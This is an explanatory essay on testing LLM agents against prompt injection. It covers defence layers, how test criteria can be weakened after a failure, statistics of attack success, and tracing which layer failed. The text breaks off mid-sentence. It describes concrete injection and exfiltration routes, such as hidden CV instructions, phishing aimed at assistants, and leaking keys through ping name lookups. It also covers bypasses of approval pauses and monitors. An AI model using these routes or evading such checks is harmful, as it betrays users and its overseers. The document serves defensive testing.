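# Responding to failed prompt-injection and security tests: repairing the enforcement without weakening the test

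## What a prompt-injection test checks and which components enforce it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads while working, and the model follows them although neither its user nor its developer gave them. The attack does the most harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as email, a browser or a shell. An agent that follows the wrong instruction may forward a confidential file or pay a false invoice, whereas a chatbot produces a bad answer. Developers therefore add components around the model to stop such actions, and they attack their own systems to test whether the components work.

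*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request enter the model's context, the running text from which it produces its next output. The model writes a tool call (a tool's name and arguments), ordinary software executes the call, and the result goes back into the context, where the model reads it before writing the next call. If a tool call retrieves a stranger's email, that email therefore enters the same context as the user's request.

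In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model and tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing somebody else's task. Tests of agents mostly concern the indirect kind. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it for interview. Criminals already use indirect injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had analysed phishing emails containing a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox.

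### Why the model cannot be the boundary

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the input can never become a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix does not carry over to language models, because a model has no separate place for commands and predicts each token (word fragment) from a single sequence. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them.

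*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model maps instructions and data into one vector space and nothing external enforces a separation. The proof does not cover how often attacks succeed in practice. On one benchmark, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). Because a model can still fail to resist an attack, a system that must never perform a certain action needs something besides the model to prevent it.

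### The layers, from incoming text to final action

The first component is an input filter, which receives incoming text before the model does and can discard a message, cut out a passage, or strip invisible characters and hidden HTML. It has no information about what the agent will later do with the text. Lists of forbidden phrases fail because an attacker can always rephrase, and more sophisticated classifiers have the harder problem of detecting lies. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a real attack on ChatGPT, an email that reads like routine correspondence about a restructuring and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles. A filter could identify the email as an attack only by determining that this claim was false. The attack worked in half of the trials with one particular user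 request.

The model's own training is the next layer. Unlike most filters, the model works on the whole context, so it can compare an injected instruction with what the user asked for and decline to act on it. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) summarises several ways to train for this. The instruction hierarchy teaches a model to prioritise more privileged instructions, StruQ retrains it to treat prompt and data as separate channels, and SecAlign rewards it for preferring the legitimate response. Spotlighting, which labels untrusted text, also depends on this layer because a label has no effect unless the model acts on it.

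A tool-call policy can permit or reject each tool call the model proposes. The policy engine receives the tool's name and arguments and, in some designs, a record of where each argument came from. A rule might allow the mail tool to send only to addresses that the user has typed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as untrusted and relies mainly on a "reference monitor", a component that checks every security-relevant action before execution and that nothing can bypass. The rule stays the same however persuasive the injected text is. But someone has to write a rule that matches what the user wanted, and the tasks change with every request. In Progent, one such system, a language model writes the policy and deterministic code enforces it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out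 in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that an attacker may therefore target the model that writes the policy instead of the code that enforces it. A call can also satisfy every rule and still do harm, for instance by sending the wrong file to a permitted address.

The sandbox and the network limits work below the level of the tool call. They restrict what the machine does, such as opening files, starting programs and making connections. They can confine an agent to one folder or a short list of servers, whatever the tool call's stated purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a command that checks whether a server responds. Claude Code asked for human approval before many network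 commands, but `ping` was on the list of harmless ones. `ping` looks up a server's name before contacting it, and the attacker had the agent put the stolen keys into that name. A network limit that covered name lookups would have stopped the keys from leaving. But a sandbox can do little about a message sent through the mail provider's own server, because the agent needs that connection for its ordinary work.

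Output checks and human approval come last, acting on whatever is about to leave the system, such as a message, link or payment. OpenAI's Safe Url looks for information from the conversation in an outgoing web request, and either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks the transmission. A human approver can in principle judge purpose, which no rule does well, but sees only what the prompt displays and may click through without understanding it. A check must run before the action to block it, and a warning that comes afterward is only monitoring. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, when the security firm Salt Labs emailed disguised code to the agent Manus, Manus warned its owner only after running the code. The company behind Manus has since patched the flaw.

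### The parts of a test

The most widely used design is that of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a chat workspace. Each attack case pairs a user task ("How many appointments do I have today?") with an injected task, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. The case also specifies the channel through which the untrusted content reaches the agent, such as an email body, a web page or a file. Within each environment, *AgentDojo* combines every user task with every injected task. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 injected tasks, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629.

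A success check then decides whether the attack worked. In AgentDojo it is a small program that inspects the state of the simulated world after the run, for example whether the outbox contains a message to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. Because the program checks the final state, the system passes if the model falls for the injection but the tool-call policy blocks the message. A test of the model alone would have counted the same attack as successful.

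An attack success rate means very little without the number of attempts and the channel. The number of attempts is as much a part of the test as the cases are, because a model's output varies from run to run. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five injected tasks on an October 2024 Claude model, first once each and then 25 times each. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been nearly 100%, so the risk must have varied greatly between tasks. The channel can matter even more. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, show no successful attack in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards,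 attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the two-hundredth.

Finally, someone must set the permitted failure rate. It may be zero, or it may differ between injected tasks, because an agent tricked into running a malicious program does more damage than one tricked into sending a harmless note. The cases, attempts per case, success check and permitted failure rate together make up the criterion, which is the full standard for passing.

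### Three measures, and the agent that refuses everything

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the success check finds that the attacker reached the goal. Some testers count by case instead, and record a case as lost if any attempt succeeds. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack the share it completes when an attack is present. (AgentDojo's version of this last measure is stricter: the agent must complete the task and also cause none of the attacker's side effects.)

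Imagine an agent that answers every request with a refusal. No injected instruction ever takes effect, so its attack success rate is 0%, a perfect score. Its benign utility and its utility under attack are 0% too, and nobody would use it. Real defences come closer to this than one might expect. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, who explicitly count a safe refusal as a failed attack, measured an agent with and without an injection detector on AgentDojo:

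| Agent (GPT-4o) | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| With detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |

The detector greatly improves the result in the first column, but the agent behind it finished only half as many ordinary tasks. An agent's incompetence can also improve its result in that column. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models were often harder to attack, in part because they could not carry out the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

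Utility scores can also miss a loss of usefulness caused by a defence. Wang and colleagues observe that most benchmarks state the whole user task in the request, so a defence can discard whatever the agent reads along the way and lose few points. An assistant behind such a defence could not carry out a request to "do what the checklist in the shared folder says".

### Static and adaptive attacks

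All of these figures depend on who wrote the attacks and when. A static attack is written in advance and doesn't change with the defence. An adaptive attack comes from someone who knows the defence or revises the attack based on how the system responds. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is very easy to build a defence against any specific attack, so they intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks.

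In CAISI's experiment with the same 2024 model, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) then developed new attacks against that model on some of the user tasks, and these succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they had held back. The gap is smaller on a recent model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro reduced a static attack's success rate to 0.0%, but an adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. A zero rate on a static set therefore depends as much on which attacks the set contains as on the system being tested.

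### Repair, test correction and weakening

When a test fails, a team can change the system or the test. A repair changes an enforcement component and leaves the test's criterion unchanged. One such component is Safe Url, which OpenAI added for cases in which an attacker does convince the model. It stops the model from transmitting data, regardless of what led the model to try.

Test correction means changing a test that does not measure the security requirement behind it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found such a test in Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark. It counts any use of certain "attack tools" as a successful attack, even though several of the tools do nothing harmful, so an agent could fail without breaching any requirement. The correction favours the defence that Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose, so an outsider has good reason to check their argument, though this does not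 count against the correction itself.

Weakening a test means changing its criterion so that an insecure system is more likely to pass. Suppose a team requires an attack success rate of at most 1% within 15 attempts. Claude Opus 5, at 2.0%, would fail. If the team then allowed only one attempt, the same model would score 0.2% and pass, though its security hadn't changed. (Anthropic publishes both rates; the 1% threshold is hypothetical.) Correcting a test can look identical in the records, since it also edits the test and may turn a fail into a pass. Reviewers can tell the two apart by checking whether the old test measured the requirement incorrectly or the new one no longer enforces it.

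### A hypothetical mail assistant

A hypothetical company is about to release an assistant that reads and searches a user's mailbox, opens attachments, and drafts and sends replies. The assistant has a component at every layer: a filter on incoming content, a model trained to ignore instructions found in mail, a policy on the sending tool, a sandbox with network limits for attachments, and an approval prompt for some outgoing messages. The security requirement is that no attack may cause mail to reach an address the user did not authorise.

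The company's testers write 200 attack cases, each with a user task, an injected task, a channel and a list of addresses the user has authorised. They allow up to 10 attempts per case and stop at the first success. The success check compares the recipients of all delivered mail with the list. The permitted failure rate is zero. The testers also run the user tasks without attacks to catch an assistant that has stopped sending mail.

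Six of the 200 cases fail, so the attack success rate is 3% by case and about 0.3% by run. The rate by run is lower because the assistant resisted all ten attempts in each of the other 194 cases, which brings the total to between 1,946 and 2,000 runs. The assistant fails the test by either measure. So far, the testers know only that in six cases a message reached a recipient who was not on the list. Any of the five layers, or the list itself, could be at fault.

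## What a pass shows, and what is lost when the criterion changes after a failure

The mail assistant's developers can turn a failure into a pass by repairing the assistant or by loosening the criterion. A pass is stronger evidence of security when an insecure system would rarely pass the same test.

### A pass as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true after a result comes in. They equal the odds before the result multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the system is sound, meaning that it meets the security requirement, and the result is a pass.

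Suppose the company initially thinks the assistant is as likely to be sound as unsound, so the odds are 1 to 1. Sound systems pass the test 95% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so after a pass the odds are 9.5 to 1 and the probability that the assistant is sound is about 90%. With a laxer test, which sound systems pass 99% of the time and unsound ones 60%, the ratio is only 1.65, and a pass raises the probability to about 62%.

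These percentages are invented, but one edit to the mail assistant's criterion would produce figures close to the second pair. The criterion allows no failures in 200 cases. If the cases are independent, an assistant that attackers can beat in 3% of cases would pass about 0.2% of the time. If the company raised the permitted failure rate to 3%, allowing six failures, the same assistant would pass about 61% of the time.

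In the extreme case, a team keeps changing the criterion until the system passes. Sound and unsound systems are then both certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pass doesn't change the odds that the system is sound. On the first set of figures, a sound system fails the original test 5% of the time and an unsound one 90%, so the original failure cut the probability of soundness from 50% to about 5%, and it stays there after the pass.

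Most teams would not go nearly that far. Suppose the team rescores the same run under the lax test, and every run that passes the strict test also passes the lax one. Then 4% of sound systems (99 minus 95) and 50% of unsound ones (60 minus 10) would fail the strict test and pass the lax one, and the probability that this assistant is sound is about 7%. A customer who hears only about the lax test would put it at 62%.

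A repair changes the system, so a later pass is evidence about the repaired version. The earlier failure still has some bearing on that version because most of the parts are the same. Rerunning the six failed cases proves little, because a patch that only recognised those six would also pass.

### No failures in 200 cases

Suppose the repaired assistant passes all 200 cases. If the cases are independent and each has a probability p of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^200. That chance falls to 5% when p is 1.49%, so passing all 200 rules out a failure rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. For any reasonably large number of cases n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The testers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

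Test cases are often less independent than they look. For example, AgentDojo's 240 office cases share only 6 injected tasks. If an attack's success depended only on the injected task, there would effectively be 6 cases, and a clean result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The effective number of cases is presumably somewhere between 6 and 240.

Repeated attempts at one scenario also shouldn't be counted as independent tests, because they have a great deal in common. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic describes 129 browser scenarios in which professional red-teamers' attacks had 10 attempts each. No attack succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3% of scenarios. Using all 1,290 attempts as n would give 0.2%, which is far too low.

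The rule also assumes that the cases are a random sample of what the system will meet later. Attack cases are not, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Testing with more attacks of the old kind would not have revealed this, because it would only have given a tighter bound on the success rate of those attacks.

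A clean result may only mean that the attacker was weak. Claude Opus 4.5, with extended thinking on, resisted all 200 attempts in every scenario of a test where it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the benchmark and said it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that when the next model, Opus 4.6, operated a graphical interface, attackers got through in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. Stronger attacks or a weaker model could explain the increase, and the two results alone don't show which.

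The sample can be biased against the system as well. For the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, on which Opus 5 scored its 2.0%, Anthropic reports selecting 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models, so they are stronger than typical attacks. Anthropic's adaptive tests also let the attacker practise on the same scenarios used for scoring, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target deployment. I would therefore be wrong to treat such a rate as a forecast for deployment.

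 It is a fairer basis for comparing two versions of one system under the same attacks.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three measured rates for that model, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. (Narisetty and colleagues describe these as results for coding agents. They match the attempt counts of Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark, and the coding table in Anthropic's system card has much lower figures, 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200.)

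| Attempts | Measured | If every case had a 4.7% rate | If 63% of cases had a 7.5% rate and the rest 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The third column applies the formula unchanged and predicts near-certain success by the hundredth attempt. This is wrong because the formula assumes the same success rate for every case. When rates differ, attacks succeed early on the easy cases, and later attempts go mostly to cases where they rarely or never succeed. The figures in the last column come from a made-up division of the cases into two groups, and they are within a percentage point of all three measurements. The remaining 37% of cases may still be unsafe, since a case where one attempt in 10,000 succeeds would almost always withstand a hundred.

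Opus 5's results show the same unevenness. In the graphical-interface test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. Anthropic found that all 15 were in one scenario, which therefore failed about once in 13 attempts. A developer who looked only at the 0.54% would assume a slight weakness in every scenario. If every scenario had the same success rate, about nine would have been broken at least once. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded and broke 13 of 40 scenarios, where equal rates would predict about 27.

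The number of attempts allowed, k, can decide whether a model passes. If the limit were a 5% attack success rate, Opus 4.5 would pass Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark at one attempt and fail it at ten. On the newer Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, Opus 4.8 (0.5% at one attempt, 5.5% at 15) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1% and 20.0%) would also pass at one attempt and fail at 15, while Opus 5 would pass at both. Anthropic published this comparison and tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

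The question of attempts still applies to later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 is less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that most of its remaining weakness is in operating graphical interfaces.

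Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of being detected, which favours a criterion that allows few attempts. But it also notes that one malicious text on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page. An attacker who posts such a text gets thousands of attempts without returning to the same victim. I think the second point matters more for a mail assistant with many users.

 

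### Goodhart's law and the reuse of a test set

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the regressional variant, choosing the best score selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its input filter on 200 cases, and each version really lets through 3% of attacks. If the results vary independently, there is about a 71% chance that at least one version will let through 1% or less in the test. The team would ship that version and believe that it had cut the failure rate by two thirds.

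In the extremal variant, a relation that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extreme. Among working agents, a lower attack success rate generally goes with better security, but an agent that refuses everything has the lowest rate of all. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. If all the test attacks sent mail to one invented domain, a developer could cut the attack success rate to zero by blocking that domain, but the assistant would be as easy to hijack as before.

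The adversarial variant involves people with aims of their own. A supplier whose contract depends on the score may fit its filter to the published test cases. Attackers can also read those cases and write attacks that differ from them.

In all four variants, unsound systems pass more often than before, even though nobody has edited the criterion. In the first worked example, tuning alone might raise their pass rate from 10% to 60%.

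Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) studied a general form of the problem in *The reusable holdout*. Analysts commonly build a model on part of their data and check it on the rest. The check is valid only once, because if the analyst revises the model after seeing the result, information about the held-out data leaks into the model. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this on random data, where no model could truly do better than 50%. When an analyst used the held-out data to help choose variables, the model scored above 60% on those same data.

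Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. If the results on the working data and the held-out data agree within a margin, the analyst sees only the working-data result; otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added. A security team can apply a crude version of this idea by keeping some attack cases from the people making the repair and telling them only whether the system passed. But Thresholdout protects a sample from a fixed population, and attackers keep changing the population of attacks, so held-out cases become outdated even if nobody looks at them.

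A test set can also become uninformative because systems have improved. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark after Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, because it could barely distinguish one model from the next. Such scores are not a sign of cheating, and the models may well be better, but when nearly every candidate passes, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

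### Ways to weaken a criterion

Without touching the assistant, the company could make its six failures disappear in several ways.

- It could raise the permitted failure rate from zero to 3%. Changing the unit has a similar effect: a 1% limit looks strict, and the assistant meets it if the company counts by run (about 0.3%) instead of by case.
- It could drop the six cases as unrealistic, or have the test program skip them and report that nothing failed. Adding 400 easy cases would dilute the rate to 1% and might even look like extra diligence.
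- It could allow fewer attempts. If each of the six cases gives way on one attempt in ten, a single-attempt test has a 53% chance of missing all six.
- It could relax the success check, for instance by counting a stray message only if it contains confidential text, or replace the program with a more lenient judge. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used another model as judge and found that it sometimes reported attacks that had not succeeded but missed almost none that had. A judge with the opposite tendency would produce a better score and hide real breaches.
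- It could narrow the threat model, which is the account of what an attacker can do and know. Attachments might go out of scope, or the testers might assume that no attacker knows the sending policy.
- It could rerun the test until it passed. An unsound system with a 10% chance of passing has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs.

Changes to a denominator need particular scrutiny because they can look like bookkeeping. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, counting only attacks that the model encountered. An agent that gave up before reaching the malicious page was therefore not counted as having resisted the attack. If Anthropic had divided by all the attacks it planted, any unread attacks would have lowered the rate. The unit can matter just as much. Without safeguards,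 attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.7% of browser attempts but in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%, so the same runs would pass a 5% limit measured by attempt and fail one measured by scenario.

Any of these edits could be right, for example when a case fails only because its list of authorised addresses is wrong. Removing that case helps only sound systems pass, so a later pass is stronger evidence that a system is sound. But the listed edits mostly help unsound systems, because sound ones were already passing.

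### The objection that zero is unattainable

A team that loosens a zero-failure criterion can reply that the criterion was never reasonable, since no model is immune and a product that must be perfect will never ship. This is a serious argument, because a system with even a tiny failure rate will eventually fail if testers add enough cases, so the criterion penalises thorough testing.

A non-zero limit is defensible when the team sets it before seeing the results and justifies it by the harm the remaining failures would do. Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant, and each receives one competent injection a month. At a success rate of 0.2%, attackers would hijack 200 assistants every month. A company might accept that rate if the worst outcome were an unwanted calendar entry. It could hardly accept the same rate if each success sent a stranger the contents of a mailbox. A single limit for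 all injected tasks would therefore be too strict for the calendar entry or too loose for the mailbox leak.

A limit chosen after the test can always be set just above the result. The blogger Zvi raises this complaint about a different kind of risk in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he reviews Anthropic's biological-weapons evaluations of its latest model. He agrees that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. When nobody has named such a number, readers can still learn from the measurements but very little from the verdict.

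For the mail assistant, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because the requirement concerns a single action. The policy on the sending tool can compare every recipient with the list even if an injection has completely fooled the model, so it is reasonable to require zero failures from that check.

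## Finding the layer that failed

A test of the whole system shows whether an attack got through, but not which layer stopped it or failed to stop it. Suppose one agent reads a poisoned web page and saves a summary to shared memory, and a second agent reads the summary and sends a report. If the attack fails, the first agent may have left the injected instruction out of its summary, or the second may have read the instruction and ignored it. A team about to replace the first agent with a cheaper model needs to know which happened.

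### Following a marked attack through the system

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Haochuan Kevin Wang, 2026) tracks how far each injection gets. Wang put a unique random string, called a canary, into every injected text and had a program search each tool result and tool argument for it. The program records four stages. An attack is exposed when the canary appears in a tool result, persisted when an agent writes it to memory, relayed when a second agent reads it from memory, and executed when it appears in an outgoing tool call such as an email.

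The latest abstract of *Kill-Chain Canaries*, from April 2026, gives a total of 950 runs on five models, but not all of these were attacks. Of the 764 runs in the main experiment, 256 were controls with no attack and 80 tested a defence, which leaves 428 attacks on undefended agents. (Wang's text at one point calls all 764 runs attacked, and the table that divides the attacks by scenario accounts for only 412.) In the scenario with a poisoned web page and two agents, the attacks got this far:

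| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Claude models left the canary out of their summaries all 40 times, so the second agent never received it. With GPT-5-mini, three canaries got into memory and all three reached an outgoing call. The second agent stopped none of them, but a test that recorded only the outcome would have shown the pair resisting 85% of attacks.

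A smaller experiment with poisoned PDFs suggests that it matters whether a model writes or reads the memory. When Claude Haiku wrote the memory and GPT-4o-mini read it, the canary got through in none of three runs, compared with two of three with the roles reversed. Three runs are far too few to settle this, but a team that had tested Haiku only as the writer would have no evidence about it as the reader. In the same experiment, GPT-5-mini had an attack success rate of 0% because it did not open the PDF in any of its 18 runs, according to the stage record.

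The channel made the largest difference. DeepSeek Chat executed 0 of 24 attacks planted in stored memory and 8 of 8 that arrived in a tool call's result. Wang suggests that the model trusts stored records less than live results, but notes that outward behaviour can't confirm this. The runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model's output barely varies, so the 24 memory trials are not really independent. But they came from three batches over 17 days, and chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

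Wang also tried a keyword filter on memory writes, a second model that classified outgoing queries, spotlighting, and all three together. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek still executed every attack in the web-page and tool-result scenarios, with eight runs per combination. Wang attributes this to each defence monitoring a different channel from the one the attack used. That explanation fits the classifier, which checked outgoing queries while the injections came in through tool results.

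This explanation fits the other defences less well. The memory filter could not have stopped a record that was in memory before the session began. In the web-page scenario, however, the agent wrote the poisoned summary itself, through the function that the filter scans, so either the filter received the text and let it through or it was not properly connected. The same filter stopped all 12 attacks that Wang reports for it in the PDF experiment. Wang describes spotlighting as labelling tool results, so the models may have received the label and ignored it. A log of each defence's inputs and decisions would distinguish between these explanations.

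Wang also traced successful attacks to their source. A program checked each outgoing argument for words that also appeared in earlier tool results or in memory, and counted a match if they shared at least three words or a fifth of the argument. It reconstructed the path correctly in 22 of 22 successful attacks, a subset of the 49 in the scenario table. In some of these runs, the agent sent the user's report to the right person and then a second one to the attacker, so a monitor that checked only whether a report was delivered would have recorded a success. The method identifies where the text came from, but not which component should have stopped it. It could also miss attacks in which the agent translated or encoded the stolen text, since that would leave few words to match.

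The study has one author and used between 3 and 36 runs per combination, one type of task, and undisguised injected instructions. Its defences are simple imitations of published ones. The canary can also give false positives, because an agent that quotes it in a warning to the user counts as hijacked. Wang checked the 22 runs by hand and found no such error, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports two attacks that appeared to succeed 39% and 7% of the time because the model had quoted the injected text, almost always to say that it was disregarding it.

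### Four questions to ask of each component

A canary shows how far an attack travelled. To find out why a component let it pass, a team needs to know what the component should have done. The reference monitor, an idea that goes back to Anderson in 1972, sets out three requirements for this, which Narisetty and colleagues use as a checklist. The monitor must always be invoked, so that no action bypasses it. It must be tamper-proof, so that neither the attacker nor the agent can alter it. It must also be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

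A security rule in the prompt fails this test because injected text can override it. The check has to move outside the model, but *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that this is not enough, because it must also cover every path.

After a failure, the requirements become questions about one recorded run. Their order matters, since a "no" usually makes the later ones pointless:

1. Did the component run?
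2. Did it receive the content or action that caused the harm?
3. Was its decision right?
4. Did the system carry out the decision?

The component's own log is not always enough to establish whether it ran, because an entry is missing both when an action bypassed the component and when no action took place. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) makes the general point that when a harmful effect can happen through an unobserved bypass, records of the normal path are not enough to distinguish a safe run from a bypassed one. *Kairos* (2026) similarly notes that monitors attached to an agent's tool calls receive only the actions the agent declares. The team therefore needs a second record from the place where the effect occurs, such as the mail server's delivery log. Any delivered message without a matching decision by the recipient check must have bypassed that check.

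A component can run on every request and still never receive the harmful part. Wang's query classifier is one example. The same can happen when a PDF contains instructions in tiny white letters. A person or filter examining the displayed page finds nothing, but the program that extracts the text passes the instructions to the model. The log should therefore contain the exact input to each component.

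A decision is right if it meets the security requirement, which may differ from the component's rule. Code can misapply a good rule or correctly apply a bad one. When Claude Code's approval list classed `ping` as harmless, the software applied the list correctly, but the list was wrong. If the component is deterministic, a tester can reproduce its decision by replaying the recorded input. A classifier built on a language model may return a different decision next time, so a single repetition is weak evidence.

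Finally, a correct decision may have no effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks. Five can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five a parallel action could go ahead during the pause because the framework suspended only the branch that had asked for approval. An email could already have been sent by the time the approver clicked "reject". With live models on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models tended to act one step at a time, which hid the fault, but an injected instruction could trigger it reliably.

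Error handling can have the same result. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes an agent runtime that discards errors from add-on components so that a buggy one cannot hold up message delivery. If a check tries to block a message by raising an error, the runtime discards the error and delivers the message, even though the check correctly identified the message as one to block.

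Tampering can cause a "no" to any of the four questions. An agent under an attacker's control might switch off a filter, edit its rules or alter its input, so the team also has to check whether the component and its settings were the same at the end of the run as at the start.

### How accurately people and models find the faulty step

A team could skip this questioning and ask an expert or another language model to read the transcript and identify the mistake. Several studies have measured how well that works, but on ordinary task failures with no attacker involved.

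Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They called an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several errors qualified, they chose the earliest. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15–30% of them. Automated methods identified the responsible agent at best 53.5% of the time and the step where the decisive error occurred at best 14.2% of the time.

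Missing information accounts for part of this. The logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the 184 failures could not be reliably attributed from such logs. They assembled 220 new failures with complete inputs, outputs and system settings:

| What the diagnosing model had | Right component | Right step |
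|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Inputs are worth recording, but even with all the information available, the model chose the wrong step two times out of three. Some of that error may come from the labels. Chen and colleagues' expert annotators initially scored 0.72 for agreement on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

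Which layer failed also depends on how we define fault. If a model obeys an injected instruction and the recipient check then approves the message, the model made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues instead assign fault to the later component when its job was to catch an earlier mistake and it failed to. Their rule suits enforcement better, because the designers added the recipient check assuming that the model would sometimes obey injected instructions.

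*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reader cannot tell from a transcript whether an event caused a failure or merely accompanied it. It cites an analysis of 150 agent runs in which verification errors were frequent even when the run succeeded. To establish the cause, someone has to change the suspected step and run the system again.

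Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, made this the basis of a benchmark. They restore a simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, confirm that every earlier result comes out identical, replace one action, and let the agent continue. Because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, they also replay its original action as a placebo. With five continuations of each kind, the score is

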